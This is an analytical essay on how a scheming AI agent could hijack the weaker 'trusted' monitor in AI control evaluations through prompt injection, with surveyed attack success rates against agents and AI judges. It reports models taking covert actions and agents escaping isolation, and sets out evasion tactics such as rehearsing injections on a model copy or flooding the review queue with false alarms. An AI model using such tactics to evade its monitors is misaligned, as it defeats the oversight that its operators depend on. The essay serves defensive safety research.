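# When the trusted monitor can be hijacked: prompt injection in AI control evaluations

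## What a control evaluation measures and which model it trusts

A control evaluation tests the safeguards around a capable AI agent. It estimates how safely an organisation can use the agent if the agent is secretly working against the people who run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines an AI agent as a system that carries out complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A hostile agent could, for example, slip a flaw into code it was asked to repair. Evaluators assume the agent is hostile, without trying to establish whether it is, and measure how often the safeguards would catch a harmful action. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the method in December 2023, in *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*.

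The pessimistic starting point makes sense because nobody can yet rule out hidden aims by testing for them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. As a stand-in for scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Extra training cut the rate of covert actions in o3 from 13% to 0.4%. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautioned that the models' ability to recognise a test may have distorted the results. OpenAI also wrote that it had no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly start significantly harmful scheming. A control evaluation does not need to establish whether the agent has hidden aims, because its result does not depend on the agent behaving well during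 the test. People play the agent's part, and the result holds as long as they attack at least as well as the agent could.

### The set-up in one example

Suppose a software company has an agent fix bugs in its product. The agent works through a list of tasks, and each file edit or server command counts as one action. A second, cheaper model, called the monitor, reads every action and scores how suspicious it looks. The company's engineers, whom the evaluators treat as trustworthy, can't read every action, so they read the ones with the highest scores. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the engineers have time to read 20, their review budget, the share of actions that trusted humans have time to check, is 2%.

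With a fixed review budget, the order of the monitor's scores determines which actions humans read. For example, a human reads a sabotaged edit that ranks 15th, but one that ranks 25th goes into the product even if the monitor gave it 80 out of 100. Each false alarm takes up a place in the review queue. Human reviewers are also fallible. Bengio and colleagues describe a tendency to trust AI systems more than is warranted, and they note that decisions often come too fast for human review to be practical. An evaluator may set this aside and count an attack as caught once an engineer has looked at it, which makes the safeguards look slightly better than they are.

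OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a model reviews the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, when the company uses it internally. Suspicious cases go to an investigative agent, which reconstructs the events and can run code. Much other traffic first passes through lightweight classifiers, and the reviewing model also receives a random 5% of what they let through. A random check is useful because it does not depend on the score, though here the sample goes to a model rather than a person. Human review time is also limited. Diario TI's comparison of three companies' monitoring, *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), notes that outside the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, alerts reach people during working hours at most.

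Real deployments differ from the example in at least two ways. First, the monitor in the example reads every action, but real monitors do not always do so. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). Second, the monitor in the example scores one action at a time, but some harm only shows across a sequence of steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company added monitoring of whole action sequences after failures during internal use that its earlier tests had missed.

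### The red team and the strongest attack

In a control evaluation, a red team of people or models plays the part of an adversarial agent. The red team decides which actions to corrupt and how to hide the damage, and the evaluators count how often the safeguards catch it. The evaluators also set the red team's affordances, which are everything it is allowed to know, use or do. For example, they decide whether it can read the monitor's instructions, whether it knows the review budget, how many practice runs it gets, and whether it can write free text that the monitor will read, such as code comments. Each added affordance simulates a more dangerous agent, and the result applies only to agents whose knowledge, resources and options don't exceed the red team's.

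Evaluators report a safety estimate, which is how likely the safeguards are to catch a harmful action when the agent uses the strongest attack the red team found. Suppose the red team devises three ways of hiding the sabotage, and the safeguards catch them in 95%, 90% and 40% of trials. An agent that wants its sabotage to succeed, and knows what the red team knows, will use the third method every time, so the safety estimate is 40%, not the 75% average. The true figure could be lower still if the red team missed a better method. A smaller error can also make the estimate too low. If the red team tries many methods and picks the one caught least often, part of that low rate will be luck, so evaluators need to run the chosen attack again on fresh tasks.

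Bengio and colleagues judge that deployment-time monitoring and control prevent many kinds of unintentional harm but are imperfect, especially under malicious attacks optimised to make them fail. A monitor's record on ordinary accidents is therefore poor evidence of its worst-case performance against an attacker.

### Why safety comes with a second number

The company in the example could make itself safe from the agent by switching it off. It could also have engineers read all 1,000 actions, but then the agent would save it little. A safety estimate alone doesn't distinguish good safeguards from very restrictive ones, so evaluators also report usefulness, such as the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes with the safeguards in place. They can then compare two sets of safeguards that leave the agent equally useful. If one catches 60% of attacks and the other catches 80% with the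 same review budget, the second is better.

Sandboxing restricts what an agent can access outside a closed environment. This limits the harm the agent can do but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, also the tasks it can accomplish. OpenAI tightened its research environments after the July incident, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting the higher standards caused significant costs and delays in the company's research.

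### Why the monitor is a weaker model

Operators who suspect the agent have much the same reasons to suspect any equally capable model, and a second copy of the agent might let sabotage pass. They therefore have a trusted model help watch the agent. A trusted model is weaker than the agent, and the operators judge it too limited to form a hidden plan and carry it out. The monitor is the trusted model in this role. OpenAI gave some support to this reasoning in 2025, when it wrote that it expected the potential for harmful scheming to grow as models took on more complex tasks and longer-term goals. Anthropic also uses weaker models to monitor its internal use of stronger ones, according to Diario TI.

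However, the judgement has to rest on what a model can do, not on how it ranks against other models. OpenAI and Apollo found covert actions in o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Stronger models have since overtaken all four, so a company might now be tempted to use one of them as a monitor, even though the models themselves have not changed.

The other reason is that a monitor has to read everything the agent does, which takes computation on every action. OpenAI reduces this by running light classifiers first and using more computation only on what they flag. Even so, the company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computation it covers, according to Help Net Security. Running a monitor as large as the agent on every step would be hard to justify for routine work.

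Developers have begun to base formal safety arguments on these monitors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI named monitoring, alignment training and containment as the three pillars of safer training and called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. At the end of that month, it proposed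 industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

### The usual assumption, and what prompt injection does to it

Control evaluations usually assume that the monitor makes mistakes but that nobody steers those mistakes. The monitor will sometimes give a harmful action a low suspicion score, and the red team may look for actions it tends to misjudge, such as a flaw that resembles an honest slip. But under this assumption the monitor always judges the action as its operator instructed, even when it gets the answer wrong. Evaluators can then measure how often it misses each kind of attack on a sample of tasks and expect about the same miss rate in deployment. A monitor is called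 "trusted" because of its own aims, but someone else's text may still be able to control its verdict. If so, a safety estimate based on the measured miss rate is too high.

An attacker can hijack the trusted monitor through prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads, and that makes the model follow the text's author instead of its operator. This is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as a single sequence of text. Training teaches the model to follow the instructions and treat the material as data, but the format doesn't guarantee that it will. In a direct injection, the attacker enters the text themselves, for example as a customer using the chat window of a company's assistant. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text where the model will come across it while working,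 such as in a web page, an email or a code file.

A monitor is vulnerable to prompt injection because nearly everything it reads, apart from its instructions, comes from the untrusted agent it monitors. An injection by the agent is indirect, since the text sits inside the work the monitor has to score. A third party can also plant text in a public code library, and an agent that is not attempting an attack may copy that text into its work, where the monitor reads it.

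Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although the two can share techniques and a direct injection can serve as a jailbreak. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a jailbreak as a prompt designed to get past a system's safeguards and make it produce harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. The attacker is usually the user, and the target is the model's refusals. An injection instead targets the model's obedience to its operator, and the resulting output can look harmless, as a low suspicion score does. A model that reliably refuses to help with weapons may therefore still be manipulated into giving a false verdict.

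Researchers usually measure both by the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, for a stated set of attackers and tasks. This rate averages over whatever the attackers tried, so it does not convert directly into a safety estimate, which depends only on the best attack. It also depends on what counts as an attempt. Bengio and colleagues chart developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, measuring success within ten attempts. The rates fell over that period but stayed relatively high. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the rate with ten attempts at about 50%. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p would be about 7%. The same model would score 7% with one attempt, 50% with ten, and over 99% with a hundred.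 Real attempts are not independent, since an injection that fails on one task will often fail on similar ones, so the rate probably climbs more slowly than this after the first few tries.

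## Trusted does not mean hard to hijack

Operators call the monitor trusted because they judge it too weak to plot against them. Security engineers use the word differently. Anderson's *Security Engineering* adopts a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA), in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee who sells secret key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted, because the agency's security depends on them, but not trustworthy.

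In this usage, "trusted" describes how much depends on a component, not how good the component is. Gollmann (2006) writes in *Why Trust is Bad for Security* that trusted components are the ones that can hurt you. He says that in the 1980s engineers reserved "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence that they would not fail. Programmers later blurred the distinction by calling any code that runs with many privileges "trusted code", which can suggest that the code deserves those privileges. It is easy to make the same mistake with a trusted monitor. Once engineers read only the actions that the monitor ranks highest, the company depends on it, even if no one has shown that it is reliable.

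A system's trusted computing base is everything its security depends on. The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for evaluating computer systems define it as all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. For the software company in the earlier example, that includes the monitor, its instructions, the program that assembles its input and ranks its scores, and the sandbox around the agent. The agent is outside the base, and a control evaluation in effect tests whether the company can stay secure without trusting it.

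Designers try to keep a trusted computing base small enough to check thoroughly, and they stop outside programs from altering it. Neither precaution works well when the monitor is a language model. Nobody can check the model's parameters line by line. The agent also doesn't need to alter the monitor's parameters or instructions, because it already writes much of the text that determines the monitor's output.

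### An honest program with someone else's authority

An attacker can get a program to do harm even if its code has no faults. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also given the compiler permission to write to its own system directory so it could record usage statistics, and that directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

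Hardy points out that the code that wrote the output had been correct until the engineers added the new permission. After that, the compiler acted with authority from both the user and the system, and had no way to keep the two apart. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and no ordinary user would have one for the billing records.

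A monitor can be a confused deputy too. It has the authority to influence which actions the engineers read, and an agent without that authority can use the monitor's by supplying text that controls the score. Hardy's point about the added permission also applies. If a model scores code for a monthly report that nobody acts on, hijacking it achieves little. If the company later ranks its review queue by those scores, the unchanged model becomes worth hijacking.

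Hardy's remedy is harder to transfer. In the classical problem, it is unclear whom the program is serving, according to *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web pages. With a language model, it is unclear what that person intended, because the model cannot reliably distinguish a user's request to open a page from an instruction inside the page. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that database engineers can enforce a separation between commands and data, whereas current defences for language models try to impose it on a technology that lacks it.

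David C therefore advises operators to limit the damage an injection can do. He cites a rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly to a monitor, this rule would take away its influence over the review queue, because the agent whose text it reads has none, and the monitor could no longer do its job.

### Four properties of a monitor

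Anderson defines assurance as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way. Evidence that a monitor won't plot gives assurance against that kind of failure, but little against others. It helps to separate four properties. A loyal monitor does not plot against its operators. An accurate monitor makes few errors when nobody is trying to influence it. A robust monitor is hard to steer with text. A relied-upon monitor is one whose verdicts affect what the company does.

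A monitor can be loyal, accurate, robust or relied upon without having all four properties. A small, old model may be loyal but inaccurate, missing most security flaws because it cannot follow the code. A better model may be accurate but not robust, ranking sabotage among the most suspicious actions when there is no injection but giving the same sabotage a low score when there is one. A program that gives every action 50 out of 100 is robust, since no text can change its score, but no company would rely on it. A company can also rely on a monitor that isn't loyal, for instance by using a second copy of a scheming agent as the monitor.

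Of these, the control researchers' word "trusted" covers only loyalty, but the safety estimate also depends on accuracy and robustness.

### Injectability, and why a model has no single value of it

Robustness needs a number before evaluators can include it in a safety estimate. Injectability is how often the best injection available under stated affordances turns a model's verdict. A verdict has turned if the monitor would have treated the same action differently without the injected text. The number also depends on the monitor's role (its instructions and what counts as a verdict) and on the input channel, meaning the places where the attacker can put text. As a formula:

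I(role, channel, affordances) = max over s of P(s turns the verdict)

Here s is any strategy for choosing text that the channel and the affordances allow, and P is the success rate over a stated set of tasks. The affordances can greatly affect injectability. Suppose an attacker has two injections, each of which works on a different half of the tasks. An attacker who has to choose one in advance succeeds 50% of the time. With practice runs on a copy of the monitor, the attacker can find out which one works on each task, which raises injectability to 100% even though the monitor and the two texts are the same. A red team can search only some of the possible strategies, so, sampling error aside, the success rate of its best attack is a lower bound on injectability.

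The role matters for a similar reason. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI judges, defines a judge as a function R = P_θ(X, C). The model, with parameters θ, takes the samples X and a context C, such as instructions and scoring criteria, and returns a judgement R. For a monitor, the operator writes most of C and the agent writes most of X. If the operator rewrites C, the monitor becomes a different function of X, even though θ is unchanged.

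A judge's instructions can greatly affect how often it fails under attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested AI judges that chose between two translations, using several standard sets of instructions. Under the same attack, Llama-3.1-8B failed to choose the reference translation 6.67% of the time with one set, 73.33% with another and never with a third. Of those three sets, the third was the worst for Mistral-7B, which failed 96.25% of the time. Some of these failures may be ordinary errors rather than effects of the attack, because the measure counts both. Even so, the results don't support calling any one set of instructions the safest for all models.

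Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about attack success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, with jailbreaks as their main example. A measured rate estimates an underlying probability, which is defined only for stated success criteria, attack goals and conditions. They liken careless use of such rates to comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the three-year rate for standard care. For the same reason, a developer's figure for how well a chat assistant resists injections is poor evidence of how well the same model resists them as a monitor.

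### From weakness to trust

The case for a weak monitor usually runs in three steps:

1. The model is too weak to form a hidden plan and carry it out.
2. So it reports what it sees, with mistakes but without deliberate lies.
3. So its verdict is evidence about the action.

Step 1 is a claim about capability, which operators can at least test. Step 2 follows if "lies" means lies that serve the model's own plans. Step 3 also requires that harmless actions get low suspicion scores more often than harmful ones do, since otherwise a low score is not evidence of safety.

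If the company reviews 2% of actions and nearly all actions are harmless, about 98% of harmless actions go unreviewed. If the monitor misses 20% of harmful actions, a harmless action is 98/20, or 4.9, times as likely to go unreviewed as a harmful one, so a low score is fairly good evidence of safety. If the agent can get the monitor to pass half of the harmful actions it would have caught, the share of harmful actions that go unreviewed rises from 20% to 60%, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. If the agent can do this for all of them, every harmful action goes unreviewed and the ratio is just under 1, so a low score is no longer evidence of safety.

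The monitor is equally loyal in all three versions, and equally accurate on text that contains no injection. Step 3 fails because the suspected agent writes part of what the monitor reads and can choose that text to influence the verdict. To repair the argument, an evaluator has to add the premise that the monitor's injectability is low in this role, through this channel, against an attacker with the agent's affordances. The monitor's weakness as a model does not support that premise, and would count against it if weaker models turned out to be easier to steer.

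### Doesn't every judge read what the accused has written?

Someone might object that the same reasoning would make verdicts and audits worthless, which nobody believes. Courts read statements by defendants, and auditors read accounts kept by the companies they audit.

I think the objection is right about false evidence, so a monitor is not in a special position there. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The email hides no instruction. Whether it is an attack depends on whether the approval exists, and a human clerk with only the email couldn't tell either. They argue, informally, that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some honest requests. They also ran two injection detectors on 8,400 emails,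 half of which claimed an authority that the user might not have granted. The detectors separated these from neutral emails about as well as chance. This result is less damning than it sounds, because developers train such detectors to find instructions that override the operator's, and these emails contained none.

The comparison between a monitor and a judge fails when the text under review contains instructions. A defendant can lie in a witness statement but can't use it to change the judge's duties, because the judge knows who wrote it and what authority the writer has. A monitor has no equally reliable way to tell its own instructions from the text it reviews. The difference is partly one of degree, since people also give in to flattery and pressure.

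Rehearsal makes a bigger difference. A defendant can't try a thousand statements on a copy of the judge and bring the best one to trial, but an attacker with access to the monitor's model can do something close to that. The company also runs the same monitor on every action, so a text that works once may keep working. Courts and auditors also check the accused's claims against records that someone else keeps, a protection that a monitor may lack.

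### Four hard cases

The definition of injectability has to settle cases where text changes the monitor's verdict but may not have hijacked it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that an instruction in outside data is necessary for an indirect prompt injection but not sufficient. A cooking assistant, for example, should follow the oven temperature given in a website's recipe. Under their definition, the instruction must come from a source without authority, and the resulting action must fail to serve the user's task. A monitor's task is to score actions by its operator's criteria. Text can serve that task by informing the monitor about an action, but not by replacing the criteria.

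Suppose an ordinary code comment wrongly describes a flawed function as safe, and the monitor lowers its score. The monitor is still applying the operator's criteria, but to false information. This counts as missed sabotage, which red teams already measure, rather than injectability. The boundary is less clear if the comment falsely claims that a senior engineer approved the change. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would treat a false claim of authority as an injection, but evaluators can reasonably classify it either way, provided they count it only once.

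Someone has to read the successful attacks to separate injections from misleading comments, because measurement alone can't. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge* handles a similar problem by subtracting any real change in an answer's quality from the change in its score. An evaluator of monitors can do the equivalent by keeping the harmful code fixed and changing only the text around it. This rules out real improvements to the code as the cause of a success, but misleading comments and injections would both still count as successes.

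**A hostile web page quoted by an honest agent.** *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) notes that an agent may pass forged claims of authority on to other agents, even when nobody has altered its instructions. If a quoted page changes the monitor's verdict, the page's author has carried out an injection, even if the agent meant no harm. However, an outsider will usually know less about the monitor than the agent does and have less control over where the text appears. The evaluation therefore needs a separate injectability figure for attackers with an outsider's knowledge and control.

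Tracing each piece of text to its source would help. Siu and colleagues include this in their framework as an ideal that real systems only approximate. The record of sources has to come from software that logs what the agent downloaded. If the agent supplies the record, a hostile agent can present its own text as a quotation, or quoted text as its own.

An injection can also cause false alarms by raising the scores of harmless actions. Suppose the company's engineers have time to review 20 actions, and injections push 20 harmless edits to the top of the queue. A sabotaged edit that would have ranked 15th now ranks 35th, so nobody reads it. The monitor's score for the sabotaged edit hasn't changed, so an evaluator who looks only at that score will record a failed attack. With a fixed review budget, "verdict" therefore has to mean whether an action reaches a human. If the engineers instead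 read everything above a fixed score, the false alarms waste their time and may lead them to ignore the monitor.

AI judges are sensitive to details that should not matter, so a meaningless string can happen to change the score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shift with changes as small as the order of the scoring rubric, with no attacker involved. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that systems that always return the same output can win surprisingly often on some benchmarks that use AI judges. In a single example from *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge*, irrelevant text moved two commercial judging services' scores for a flawed answer up and down by several points out of ten.

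A meaningless string that lowers the monitor's score doesn't fit the usual definition of prompt injection well, because it contains no instruction to follow. It should still count towards injectability if the affordances allow the attacker to search for such a string and place it where the monitor will read it, since the attacker only needs a low score. Errors caused by the same string appearing in a log file by accident belong in the monitor's ordinary error rate. That rate may be tiny because the string rarely occurs by chance, but an attacker who has found it can put it in every file.

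## How easily smaller models and AI judges are hijacked

If weaker models are easier to steer with text, choosing a weak monitor lowers the risk that the monitor will scheme but raises the risk that it will be hijacked. Most public evidence on this comes from tests of agents, in which an injection succeeds if it makes the agent do something harmful. Fewer studies test models that score other models' work, as a monitor does.

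### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security firm Gray Swan held on its public platform. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug. The participant could write text in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a message or a code comment. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge scored the reply.

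The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the less capable models did worse, at 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. However, Haiku ran with thinking (reasoning before the answer) switched on, while Opus and Sonnet ran without it, so the comparison isn't exact. When the researchers later tested Kimi K2 both ways on a fixed set of attacks, thinking lowered the success rate from 35% to 30%. Haiku's real disadvantage may therefore be larger than the measured difference.

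Across all 13 models, capability was only weakly linked to how often attacks succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of r = −0.31 (p = 0.3) between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

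Participants saw the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. The rates aren't an upper bound for a control evaluation, because they average over every attempt, including those by beginners, while injectability depends on the best injection available. An agent attacking its own monitor may also know as much about the task as the participants did.

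### One attempt or a hundred

Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. Only 0.5% succeeded, but they broke the model at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The 0.5% rate applies to an attacker who gets one try and no feedback, while 35% is a better estimate for one who can try many texts on a copy of the model and use whichever one works.

The two figures also suggest that some scenarios were much easier to break than others. If the 12,000 attempts had been spread evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. With an independent 0.5% chance of success per attempt, participants would have broken 1 − 0.995^324, or about 80%, of the scenarios, which is 30 of the 37, but they broke only 13. This is a rough check, because the real attempts were not evenly spread. An agent that can choose when to attack would wait for an easy scenario. The other 24 scenarios are not proven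 safe, since a few hundred failures are compatible with a small chance of success.

Opus 4.5 fares worse against stronger attacks. On a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, attackers got through its safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The first ten attempts therefore behaved almost as if they were independent, but most of the next ninety added little. An attacker who has failed a dozen times on one task may do better to switch tasks.

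### Attacks that carry over to other models

An agent may not have a copy of the monitor to practise on, so it may have to develop an injection on one model and use it on another. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer this way by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against every model. The 44 of these that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5 0% of the time and on Sonnet 4.5 1% of the time.

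The researchers explain the pattern by saying that an attack must exploit a weakness many models share to get past strong safety training. But the 44 attacks come from only 13 scenarios, which may be easy against any model, and this could explain part of the pattern. Participants could also adapt a text that had worked on one model to attack another, which would inflate the transfer rates.

Even with these doubts, the result is a problem for anyone relying on a weak monitor. An agent without access to the monitor could practise on a more robust model, perhaps a copy of itself, and expect a good share of its successful injections to work on the monitor too. The result also limits what evaluators can learn from borrowed attacks, because a monitor that resists injections collected from tests on weak models may still be hijacked by injections developed against strong ones.

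Some attacks worked on different tasks with hardly any changes. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios, across nine models. An agent with such a text could reuse it on many actions, and the monitor's failures would then be correlated rather than random.

### Longer tasks and a less tidy ranking

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 longer tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server. The agents worked in an isolated environment, entering one command at a time. The researchers planted 56 attacks in places the agents would come across while working, including files, settings and terminal output. Over 26,220 attacked runs without defences, an AI judge found that the injection had influenced the agent's behaviour in 19.6% of runs, averaged across models. The correlation between this rate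 and capability was again weak (r = −0.28), so differences in capability would account for only about 8% of the variation between models (r² ≈ 0.08).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, followed by two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano, at 8.4% each. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading Sonnet's low rate as robustness, because a cost cap cut its runs short, leaving it less chance to come across the injection or act on it. A separate check, which used a program to search for concrete traces of an attack, found a rate of 11.4% for Sonnet.

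GPT-5 did much worse than its smaller version, at 26.3%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, based on GPT-5's records, that it often treated injected instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Its capability may have helped the attacker here, because a competent agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's.

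Weak agents may sometimes accept injected instructions but fail to carry them out. For GPT-5, the AI judge's rate and the program's rate are almost the same, at 26.3% and 25.8%. For Llama-3.2-3B they are 29.9% and 16.2%, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo 16.8% and 7.5%. Failed attempts could partly explain these larger gaps, but not the whole pattern, since the program's rate is the higher one for GPT-5.4. A lack of skill would not protect a monitor in the same way, because a monitor only has to write down a low number, which takes almost no skill.

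Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on a subset of tasks and attacks where injections had worked 58.2% of the time. Two guard models, which are classifiers that screen text for harmful content, lowered this only to about 44%. Developers had designed them for conversations, not for files and terminal output. Explicit warnings about injections in the agent's own instructions cut the rate to 14.3%, and to 1.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small model. With the warnings, some models completed fewer tasks, and Gemma-3-12B's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points. The attacks stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show how well an attacker who had read the warnings would do.

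### Developers' figures for newer models

The competition tested models from 2025, and some newer ones resist injections much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. They succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 variant, and more often against the other variants.

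In both companies' ranges, the less capable models tended to be easier to hijack, but the gap between the companies was wider than the gap within Anthropic's range. Sonnet 5's rate was less than a third of Sol's, so an operator who looked only at capability could easily pick the wrong monitor. Anthropic chose to publish these figures, and its own model came first on the benchmark. OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors.

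The safeguards around a model can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, with thinking on, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. A company that builds a monitor by prompting a model directly may not get the safeguards Anthropic built for its browser product, so the figure without safeguards is a more cautious starting point for that company.

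### Models that judge

An AI judge's job is much closer to a monitor's, since it usually only returns a score or a choice. Al Masoud and colleagues divide attacks on judges into those during training, such as data poisoning, and those during use, such as prompt injections and small changes to individual words. An agent that only supplies text to a monitor is limited to attacks during use.

Those attacks often work. The survey reports that in 2024, Shi and colleagues used automated search to produce injections that succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on average against four open models, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten ones. A 2025 study by Maloyan and Namiot found average success rates of 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Some of their attacks changed the judge's own instructions, which a monitored agent normally can't do. These worked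 15 percentage points more often than attacks placed in the judged text, so the study's figures somewhat overstate the risk to a monitor whose instructions are secure.

An average over several judges can also hide a very weak one. According to the survey, a study by Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the text lowered ten judges' detection rate for unsafe content by 12% on average. ShieldLM's rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5% when the researchers combined the changes with one jailbreak. A company that uses a single monitor can therefore learn little about its own exposure from the average.

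Larger judges are not always safer. Zhao and colleagues found that trivial inputs could get judges, including ones as strong as GPT-4o, to accept empty answers as correct as much as 80% to 90% of the time. Al Masoud and colleagues trace this to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the answer given, a tendency that was stronger in larger models.

The evidence on whether attacks transfer between models is also less reassuring for strong judges than the competition was for strong agents. Shi and colleagues developed injections on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and found that they worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4. Both targets are now old, and the researchers tailored the injections to the judging task. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* found that attacks developed with full access to one model transferred poorly to others. An evaluator can't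 safely assume either that attacks developed on weaker models will work on stronger ones or that they will fail.

#### Reading the judges' success rates

The highest success rates for judges can include cases where the attack didn't change the judge's score. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge*, an attack that combined several injection methods succeeded 94.55% of the time when judges scored one answer at a time and 51.06% of the time when they chose between a poor answer and a good one. The first rate counts any rise in the judge's score after adjusting for changes in the answer's quality. If the added text lowers the answer's measured quality by 0.05 and the judge's score stays the same, the adjusted change is 0 − (−0.05) = +0.05, which counts as a success. The second rate counts only wrong choices, so it is a better measure of whether attacks change verdicts, although it includes mistakes the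 judge would have made without the attack.

The failure rate also depended heavily on the kind of work being judged. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, it was 74.0% for summaries of code and 61.7% for newly written code, compared with roughly 30% for logic, mathematics and factual questions. The researchers suggest that clear standards of correctness make a judge harder to sway. Monitors have no such standards for judging suspicion, so their task probably resembles the more vulnerable ones.

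Because a judge's instructions affect how often attacks succeed, the researchers also searched for a safer template for those instructions, changing one component at a time and testing it on a single model, OpenChat-3.5. Under one attack, the new template cut Mistral-7B's failure rate from 96.25% to 14.17%. However, OpenChat's average failure rate was higher with the new template (6.11%) than with the one the search started from (2.08%). An operator who borrows a template that did well on another model still has to test it on their own monitor.

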